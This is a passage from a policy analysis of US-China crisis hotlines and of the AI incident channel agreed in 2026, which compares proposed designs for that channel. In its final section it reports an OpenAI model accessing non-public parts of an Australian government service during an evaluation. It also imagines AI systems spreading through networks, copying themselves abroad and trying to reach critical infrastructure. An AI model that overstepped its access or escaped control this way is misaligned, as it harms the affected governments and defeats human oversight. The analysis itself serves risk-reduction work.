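Once talks began, they still depended on a few people. When Jiang left for Latin America a few days later, the process almost stopped, and Qian Qichen, a former foreign minister traveling with him, was "not available" for a call from Secretary of State Colin Powell. After Jiang returned, the two sides agreed on the text of a letter within about a day. Prueher had meanwhile gone through two acquaintances close to Jiang, one of them the president of the Bank of China, when he thought the Foreign Ministry wasn't passing on his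 views correctly.

The Foreign Ministry could not speak for the military either. It told the Americans they could see the crew on the second day, but the officers on Hainan made them wait until late on the third. This is a problem for Karson and Koh's proposal to put an AI channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political disputes than military ones. If the AI system belonged to the Chinese military, a civilian office might answer quickly but be unable to promise anything.

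### The drone that China seized in 2016

In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Chinese ship acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. China returned the drone five days after taking it.

The DTL apparently played no part, although it had been in service for eight years and the crisis annex was only a year old. The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon asked for a call without success or never asked. It may have had little reason to, because both sides knew what had happened and were arguing about who should have the drone. The radio worked, and the Chinese crew evidently understood the request.

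### Why the call of October 2020 went through

The DTL's clearest success came shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might provoke a military crisis with China to help his campaign. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen.

Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing took the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. A Chinese general who listened to Milley would find out whether his country was about to be attacked, without having to concede anything. In 1999 the bombing had already happened, and a quick call with Clinton would have given Jiang an apology that he could just as well accept a week later.

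Milley also knew what Beijing needed to hear, partly because US defense officials had already learned of the Chinese worry through Track 2 contacts. In these meetings, private experts and retired officers from the two countries talk without speaking for their governments. The first warning in this episode therefore went from Beijing to Washington through this informal channel, which didn't require a scheduled call, and the reply went over the DTL.

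The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a single case, and outsiders can't see how Chinese leaders weighed the danger. They might have done nothing even if Milley hadn't called. The explanation does fit the other cases, though. The Chinese government took the call when it feared what might happen next, and it was slow or silent when it was angry about something that had already happened.

An AI warning could easily lack both of the advantages Milley had. If an American AI system had got into Chinese networks and nobody there had noticed, Beijing would have no fear prompting it to answer the telephone, and no retired general would have passed on a worry. If Chinese technicians had noticed, their government might well be frightened enough to answer, though it might instead refuse out of anger. Karson and Koh see growing concern in China about losing control of technology, which could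 make officials more willing to listen, at least if they believed the system was out of American control too.

### Suspended lines and unanswered ones

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Milley both failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. US officials quoted by Freeman and McFarland compared the dispute to "watching two trains on a collision path". Each government knew what the other was doing and thought its own actions were justified, so a call would have clarified little. It could still have been valuable if ships or aircraft had collided during China's military exercises around the island.

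Karson and Koh point out that China did not formally suspend the DTL, but they argue that it made the line effectively unusable when it canceled several other military dialogues. One was the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the annual meeting where the two ministries were supposed to review the past year's DTL calls.

A suspended channel and an unanswered one cause different problems, though writers on hotlines often treat them as the same thing. Suspension is usually public. On May 10, 1999, for instance, China announced that it was suspending talks with the United States on human rights, arms control and international security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) describes how the Chinese military has suspended exchanges while blaming American "obstacles", such as arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance flights. A government that suspends a channel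 can demand something for restoring it, and the other government knows at once that it has to find another route.

If a line still exists but nobody answers, Washington cannot tell for the first day or so whether the Chinese officer is waiting for permission or the leadership has decided not to talk. The caller may lose hours before trying somebody else. But Beijing can start answering again whenever it likes, without negotiating or appearing to give in.

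The 2015 annex would reduce the uncertainty if both sides followed it, because it calls for a written yes or no within 24 hours. Even if the answer were no, the Pentagon would know to try an embassy or a retired general. But a day is a long time to wait when an AI system is spreading through computer networks.

The sender might be able to avoid the wait by putting the warning and its technical details in the written proposal for a call, which has to include a reason. The Chinese Defense Ministry would then have the facts even if nobody agreed to talk. The annex doesn't mention such a use, and the Foreign Affairs Office that receives the proposal would have to recognize that it was more than a scheduling request.

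## The unanswered calls after the 2023 balloon shoot-down

On February 4, 2023, just after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked the Chinese Defense Ministry for an urgent call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The ministry refused. The day before, Beijing had said the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course, but Washington didn't believe it. Of the disputes between the two countries, this one comes closest to an argument over a machine that one government says it could not control.

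### From Alaska to South Carolina

The balloon entered US airspace over Alaska on January 28, crossed into Canada two days later and came back over northern Idaho on January 31. It flew at about 60,000 feet, well above airliners, but people could see and photograph it from Montana, which has silos for American nuclear missiles. The Pentagon announced the intrusion on February 2.

The next day, China's Foreign Ministry expressed regret and said the craft was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that could barely steer and that strong winds had blown far off course. Within hours, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing planned for that weekend, as Lee (2023) reported in *America's top diplomat is cancelling his high-stakes trip to China*.

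The fighter shot the balloon down off the coast of South Carolina on the afternoon of February 4. Spokesman Pat Ryder said the Pentagon requested a secure call with Wei "immediately after", according to The Vibes' *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023).

The Chinese ministry confirmed that it had turned down the request for a call, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023), and it had no obvious reason to invent a refusal. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* instead says the call "went unanswered", which suggests that nobody picked up. If the ministry refused in writing within a day, it followed the crisis procedure agreed in 2015.

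China's defense ministry publicly explained on February 9 why it had refused the US request for a phone call. Its spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, blamed the "irresponsible and severely wrongful practice of the US side", which he said "did not create the due atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

China was still discussing the balloon through diplomats and in public, but it would not have Wei speak to Austin. Blinken had spoken by telephone with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, on February 3, and a Chinese vice foreign minister protested to the US embassy on February 5. By the following day, Beijing was publicly accusing the United States of indiscriminate use of force, according to Fortune's *China says Biden 'overreacted' by shooting down its 'civil unmanned airship'* (2023).

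Over the next week, the US military looked harder for small, slow objects, and American fighters shot down three more of them, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. President Biden said on February 16 that nothing suggested the three were connected to China and that they were probably private or research balloons. If the ministries had talked, the Americans might have learned whether China was missing any other balloons, although they might not have trusted the answer.

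### What was true in the Chinese explanation

The Biden administration said at the time that the balloon was meant to spy on American military sites, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The State Department said photographs from US aircraft showed antennas that a weather balloon would not need.

American officials later moved much closer to Beijing's account of the balloon's course. In June 2023 Biden told political donors that the balloon had blown off course and that President Xi Jinping hadn't known where it was. Ryder said the same month that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States, partly because of American countermeasures. In September General Milley told CBS News that it was a spy balloon but that the intelligence agencies were highly confident it had gathered nothing. He also said its motor could not have held a course against the winds at that height.

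If these officials are right, the wind had apparently blown the balloon off its intended course, as China said, but the balloon was not the civilian weather craft China described. Most of the evidence for both conclusions is still secret. In February 2023, photographs were enough to discredit the claim about the balloon's purpose, and after that Washington had little reason to believe the claim about the wind.

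A government that lost control of an AI system that a military agency had built to break into networks would be similarly tempted to call it a research model. The other country's technicians could discover its purpose by studying it in their own networks, and their leaders would then probably dismiss the claim of an accident too. The government would do better to admit the loss of control and say nothing about the system's purpose.

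The balloon incident is only partly comparable to an AI emergency. The balloon was a single object that anyone could watch, and the Americans had a week to decide what to do. They waited until it was over water to shoot it down, then collected the wreckage. An AI system could copy itself to other countries before two ministries could arrange a call.

The refusal also didn't block a warning, because the balloon was already in the sea when Austin asked for the call. A call would have been more useful in the last days of January, when China could have explained the drift before the American public heard about it. No public account describes either ministry using the DTL in those days. If Biden was right about Xi, the people who had lost the balloon either had not noticed or had not told the leaders who could warn Washington.

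### Fourteen months to the next call

Wei left office in March 2023. His successor, Li Shangfu, had been under US sanctions since 2018 over China's purchase of Russian weapons, and that June he declined to meet Austin at a conference in Singapore. Blinken made his postponed trip to Beijing later that month but came home without an agreement to restore military contacts.

Fortune's *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks* (2023) reported in late October that the two militaries seemed to be restarting their dialogue despite continuing disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Xi had just dismissed Li, so for about two months China had no defense minister for Austin to call. Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks when they met in California on November 15. In December Milley's successor, General Charles Q. Brown, held a video call with his Chinese counterpart, General Liu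 Zhenli. Austin finally spoke with a Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, on April 16, 2024, more than 14 months after Wei's refusal (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024).

The South China Morning Post reports that meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea, which China had suspended after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, also resumed in 2024. That September, the American and Chinese commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan and the South China Sea held their first video call.

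The revival lasted about a year, until Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos in November 2024. Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) called the refusal the first breakdown in a year. Refusing a scheduled meeting is less dangerous than refusing a call in a crisis, but Beijing's reason resembled Tan's in that China objected to something the United States had done.

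### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland collect several explanations for this behavior. Outsiders can't read the Chinese government's internal records, so the best way to test an explanation is to check it against both the calls Beijing accepted and those it refused.

The most quoted explanation compares a hotline to a seatbelt that makes a reckless driver feel safe enough to speed. US ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a phone call can keep a collision from escalating, the Pentagon can run these operations at lower risk and may run more of them. Chinese leaders also suspect that rules for safe encounters make the operations look legitimate.

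Li Shangfu made a similar argument at the Singapore conference in June 2023. He said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away from other countries' territory, and his advice was "mind your own business". Beijing tends to see American proposals for crisis lines as a distraction from what it considers the root cause of the trouble, Washington's failure to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests".

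The worry is reasonable. Russia's notice before the Oreshnik launch in 2024 made a deliberate threat safer to carry out, and a hotline to Beijing could do the same for an American patrol. But the argument fits the balloon case poorly, because the intruder was Chinese, and refusing to discuss a balloon over Montana did nothing to discourage American patrols near China. Freeman and McFarland also offer no evidence that the US military becomes more careful when China doesn't answer. American patrols near China continued through 2022 and 2023, when most military contacts were suspended.

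### Silence as leverage

Refusing a call can also be a bargaining tool, because a general who quickly reassures the Americans gives up some of the pressure on them. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese experts have published articles that treat crises as chances to show resolve and gain an advantage in negotiations. Chinese military strategists have been refining ideas about controlling escalation for about 25 years, and their current concept, "effective control" of a crisis, allows for deliberately raising tension.

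American eagerness to talk makes silence more valuable to China. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House official responsible for the Indo-Pacific, was already urging Chinese leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). After China suspended the military talks in August 2022, the Biden administration spent more than a year asking for them to resume. Xi could then grant the request at a summit while giving up little.

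Beijing's gain from refusing Austin's call in February 2023 is less clear. At a State Department (2023) briefing on February 9, a reporter was already asking about sanctions on the Chinese government. The next day, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to six Chinese organizations that it linked to the balloon program. Perhaps the refusal was aimed at a Chinese audience that had just watched Americans celebrate shooting down a Chinese craft, which would be a political motive but not a source of leverage over Washington. The strategists' articles are weak evidence in this case because nobody has shown that they influenced the decision.

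### Who is allowed to talk

Another explanation is how the Chinese government works. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up. An American officer can often make decisions during an emergency, while a Chinese officer who talks to foreigners without permission risks being accused of working under foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and government and settled on a response, which can take days or longer.

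Disputes over rank add to the delay. In May 2021, Pentagon officials told reporters anonymously that Austin's office had tried three times to reach China's top military officer without an answer. The state-run newspaper Global Times replied that China had offered to arrange a conversation with the defense minister, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The Americans apparently wanted to reach an officer with real command over the forces, while the Chinese offered the official whose title matched Austin's.

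The need for permission explains silence better than it explains a refusal. In February 2023, the Chinese government had a public explanation ready a day after the Pentagon's announcement, and Wang Yi spoke by phone with Blinken that same day, so the government could evidently decide what to say. The Defense Ministry took five days to publish its reasons for refusing the call, but it had refused the call sooner than that.

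Even so, this explanation may be the most worrying one for an AI emergency, because it doesn't depend on hostility. Even if Chinese leaders were frightened by a runaway AI system and wanted to cooperate, they would still have to meet, agree and authorize someone to speak. Until they did, an officer who received the warning might understand it but not dare to answer.

### The weaker side

Chinese scholars often point to the difference in military power. Hu Bo of Peking University, as Freeman and McFarland summarize him, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly balanced, but the United States and China are not. The weaker country can't speak as openly as the stronger one when the two negotiate crisis arrangements. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and is highly secretive.

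The Cold War comparison supports them to some extent. Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might strike first, and each knew the other shared that fear, so they had a common reason to keep talking. China had a much smaller nuclear force and relied partly on American uncertainty about the force's size and location. Regular exchanges about missiles could have made it easier to find.

A short conversation about a balloon would have revealed nothing of the kind. Freeman and McFarland also describe a strong counterexample from the 1950s. By some counts, President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times, and China had none until 1964. Although the two governments did not recognize each other, they agreed to regular talks and quietly kept them going until 1971. The talks were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, but historians give them some credit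 for reducing the risk of war.

If military inequality were the main obstacle, China should become more willing to talk as its forces grow. Military contacts did increase in 2026, but political relations also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the balance of power contributed.

### Whether it was a crisis at all

The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an emergency. Unlike when Milley called in 2020, nobody in Beijing had reason to expect war in 2023, when the dispute was over a balloon that the Americans had already destroyed. Austin thought the line was meant for times like the hours after a shoot-down, but Wei may have seen the call only as an American's attempt to explain himself after using force.

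An older case also suggests that Beijing communicates when it expects war. In 1950 China sent indirect warnings that it would enter the Korean War if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South Korea. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington never asked Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, with calamitous results.

The unanswered calls after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan are harder to explain this way. China launched missiles into the waters around the island, so it must have thought the matter serious, yet Austin and Milley couldn't reach their counterparts. The explanation works only if "crisis" means something narrower, such as a situation in which Chinese leaders fear an attack and don't know what the Americans intend. In 2022 they thought they understood American intentions very well.

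In this narrower sense, the explanation probably accounts for more of the record than any of the others. It also fits Tan's statement, which was about what the United States had already done. If it is right, the order of events would matter in an AI emergency. If the Pentagon found a Chinese AI system in American networks, attacked the computers running it and then asked for a call, it would be repeating Austin's approach. If it asked before attacking, the Chinese side would have a reason to answer, because the call might still affect what the Americans did.

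### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi spoke in January 2025, just before Trump returned to office, but his tariffs that April made an early summit less likely. CSIS's *Don't Blink* says that contact between the leaders directly affects lower-level channels. Military contacts followed that pattern after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, 2025. Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia. Hegseth announced that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate any problems", according to The Watch. They left the details for another meeting.

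The wording was odd, because the two militaries already had the DTL and several regular forums. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a "longstanding ritual" that was unlikely to have any practical effect. They believed that China values negotiations about crisis lines mainly for repairing relations after a quarrel, and that Americans mistake this for a wish to use the lines during one.

In December 2025, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, met Major General Ye Jiang in Washington for the annual policy talks. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* records that Smith asked for a wider range of contacts between the militaries. On July 23, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, received a senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu. Robson (2026) describes this meeting as one of several signs of a renewed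 effort after years of disrupted dialogue.

The main promise came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments announced it together with the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in the same article that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make improved relations last.

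On November 2 and 3, officials from both militaries met in Washington for the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The American statement calls the group annual, but the Chinese Defense Ministry counted this as its fourth meeting, and the two countries set up the group in 2020. The ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, said they had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) adds that Hegseth might soon visit China. Neither side's account mentions the memorandum by name.

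The American side may be causing the delay. On November 17, Prensa Libre's *Estados Unidos y China negocian acuerdo para evitar crisis militares* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations. The claim comes from a single newspaper, but it is a reason to question the habit of blaming every delay on Beijing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations. Xi also called for closer communication on AI risks, but the official Chinese account, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the military memorandum. By early December neither government had announced a signing.

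Chinese and American naval officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to review the year's encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes an unnamed Chinese military expert who said that good communication and emergency procedures could keep unexpected incidents from escalating. American officials had been telling Beijing much the same for years. The state press may be printing the argument now because relations are good, so the article is little evidence of whether a Chinese minister would take a call after the next shoot-down.

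Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum. Another voluntary text that, like the 2015 annex, lets ministers refuse a call would not have changed what happened in February 2023. A commitment to accept an urgent written message, even when the minister won't talk, would have let Austin's explanation reach Wei that day.

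## The US–China AI incident channel agreed in 2026

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government mentioned it in one sentence of a longer statement about Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. By early December, neither had said who would answer a warning or whether the channel was open. Researchers had been proposing such channels since 2024, and their designs give a better idea of how one might work than the official texts do.

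### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the year before. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

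A few weeks later, Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the two countries should copy the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Christian Ruhl manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He wanted either a new line for civilian and military AI incidents or an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing lines. The two countries could also agree to announce large AI training runs and new military AI systems, much as the 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches.

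Those announcements would have given the operators routine messages to send, which an AI channel otherwise lacks. But Ruhl was relying on an executive order that required companies to report such plans to the US government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Ruhl gives two examples of when a government might call. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that the drone's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system from a third country's leading lab is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The second call would be politically easier because neither government would have to admit a failure, but it is less likely, since the most powerful models come from the United States and China.

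No AI hotline followed under Biden, but later in 2024 he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made this policy conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Interest revived in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to the model, so they could strengthen their defenses. It included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. According to Karson and Koh, Mythos worried Chinese specialists on AI risk and seems to have pushed the Trump administration toward closer oversight of powerful models.

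Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that he expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. On May 19 China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is broader and vaguer than the protocol Bessent described.

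The talks took about four months to begin. Reuters reported on the planned dialogue on July 21, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators, Asia Times also reported, said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training their own systems on the models' output. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

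### Bessent's proposal of September 20

Twelve days after that accusation, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the AI talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has long wanted to reopen.

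The Chinese side was noncommittal. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent gave reporters no details of how the alerts would work. He said that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Because the ministry's claim is limited to that mechanism, it is consistent with the Geneva meeting of 2024.

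Arms control negotiators and foreign ministers set up the older channels with Moscow, but the officials who negotiated the AI incident channel work mostly on tariffs, rare earths and farm products. They had a working relationship, and a summit was four days away, which probably helped them finish quickly. Negotiating through them also made the channel part of the two countries' trade bargaining.

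### Two texts and two names for AI

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late in the evening of Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), about seven hours later. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both AI passages, which are three sentences long and nearly identical. The table shows the differences.

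| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement, though Beijing apparently did not dispute the term in public.

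The White House uses "SI" as a new name for AI, but many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who read the American text in the researchers' sense could conclude that the channel didn't cover a malfunctioning coding agent, while the American sender took for granted that it did. One line in an annex saying that the terms mean the same thing would remove the problem, but neither government has published an annex.

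Both texts say that the countries agreed "to establish" a channel, which is a promise to build one. The older hotline memorandum and the agreement on the nuclear centers were more detailed, and both described the equipment. The AI announcement is closer to Presidents Clinton and Putin's 2000 announcement of a joint early-warning center in Moscow, which never opened.

### November's speech, summit and missing meeting

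Bessent returned to the subject on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. The two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two countries had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, so the channel was apparently not yet operating. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

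A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. China's public summary didn't mention model testing or the other topics Bessent had listed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official account published by Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump included "super intelligence" in a list of areas for cooperation, after farm products and energy. The account does not mention the AI incident channel.

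On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article's introduction still described the next exchange as set for November, but by early December no public report had confirmed that it took place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the conversation would advance the dialogue. They may also have missed the date.

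A delay of a few weeks would matter little on its own. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could announce something there. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship, and agreement on the channel's details would depend on that relationship too.

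### What the governments haven't said

Nobody has announced who will staff the channel. Bessent's role suggests that the US Treasury controls the negotiations, but it gives little indication of which office would have someone on duty overnight who could read a technical report. It is equally unclear who would run the line in China. He Lifeng led the talks, and the Foreign Ministry and the country's internet regulator are plausible candidates.

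The trigger for using the channel is also undefined. Bessent spoke of national security threats in September and "serious incidents" in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be grave enough or what kinds of notifications each side would give.

A real case shows how hard it can be to decide which incidents to report. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have called the incident minor because the model had harmed nobody. A Chinese official would have seen an American system inside a Chinese government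 network a few months after the Mythos announcement. If the rule let the sender decide whether to report, Beijing might have learned of the incident from the news.

Bessent wants each side to notify the other swiftly, but no public text sets a deadline for notifying or replying, or specifies whether the receiver should acknowledge a notification. Even the slow, voluntary rules for the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) call for a written answer within 24 hours.

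The largest gap is what happens after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. The 1971 agreement at least required the owner of a nuclear weapon involved in an incident to make it harmless. The September texts don't commit either government to shutting anything down, preserving evidence or holding back its response while the two sides talk.

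Some people in China seem to want firmer rules than Washington does. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations and set out what the November talks should settle. The article says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Without notifications, it argues, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing.

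Penalties for silence would make the channel much stronger than the one Bessent described. They would also be hard to enforce, because a government can't easily prove that its rival knew about an incident and hid it. The article also argues that more countries should take part in AI governance, which the White House opposes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The article's proposals aren't an official position, but they suggest that the details may be difficult to negotiate even if both governments sincerely want a channel.

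### The IAPS design for a notification channel

The most detailed proposal is Karson and Koh's, published after the Beijing summit. Their channel would carry only factual, technical information about incidents. It would be voluntary and create no enforceable commitments, so neither government could gain an advantage by joining. They would limit it to the United States and China because the two countries lead in AI and a larger group would bring more competing agendas.

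They suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests advanced models. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and has a new bureau expected to deal with AI models capable of cyberattacks. CAISI has testing agreements with the main US developers, so it would know whom to call at the company whose model was involved.

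China's Foreign Ministry would be the State Department's natural partner, but it lacks technical staff. Karson and Koh would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. They also consider putting the regulator in charge, which would get a warning to specialists sooner. The regulator is both a Communist Party body and a state agency, and they think it should take part in the latter role. Chinese officers who handle military calls often have to wait for political permission, which the regulator might get faster because it is close to senior leaders.

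A three-tier framework would determine when the governments use the channel and how it operates in each case. Karson and Koh don't define the tiers in their preview, but they borrow their terms from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The tiers may follow the same lines, with routine exchanges at the bottom and joint work on an emergency at the top. That would be sensible, because a duty officer could forward a routine bulletin without approval, while a request to shut down servers would need a senior official.

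The weakest part of the design is that it excludes attribution, the question of who was responsible. Karson and Koh understandably leave it out because arguments about blame ruined the US–Russian exchange of 2016. But a government that finds an unknown AI system in its networks will first want to know whose it is. A neutral technical description would still help, because a company could recognize its own system from the details and its government could then decide whether to acknowledge it. The rule would have to allow such acknowledgments while excluding accusations.

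Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting incident reports at home. A government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Karson and Koh would still start building the channel now, because negotiating it will take time and the technology will keep advancing in the meantime. I think their reasoning holds for the diplomacy, but a finished channel would be of little use until companies were required to report incidents quickly, or at least had a strong habit of doing so.

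### A standing dialogue, or something more modest

A second proposal from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends regular meetings modeled on the US–China military talks on safety at sea. The two countries would use the meetings to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, write notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee separate subgroups for military and civilian AI, made up of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. For military AI systems that act in the physical world, the two countries would adapt their existing defense channels, including the DTL.

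The two IAPS designs fit together well. Regular meetings could settle the definitions that the notification channel needs, and the review after an incident would give both governments a reason to send an honest report, since someone would ask about it later. The choice of the maritime talks as a model is less reassuring, because China suspended them from 2022 to 2024. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks seem to have met those conditions and still stopped, although they later resumed.

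MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more limited exchange, in which specialists from the two governments would share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. To avoid repeating the Geneva talks, each delegation would need senior officials and technical experts. The agenda would exclude export controls, China's access to American models and its policy of releasing models openly.

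In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, as suggested by the industry analyst Paul Triolo, was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to an incident channel but not to any red lines, so the prediction was only partly wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander had also allowed that the governments might promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened, and the September agreement may not amount to much more than that.

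| Design | Main purpose | Who takes part | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | Urgent calls about AI incidents, on a new or existing line | Leaders and militaries | Included |
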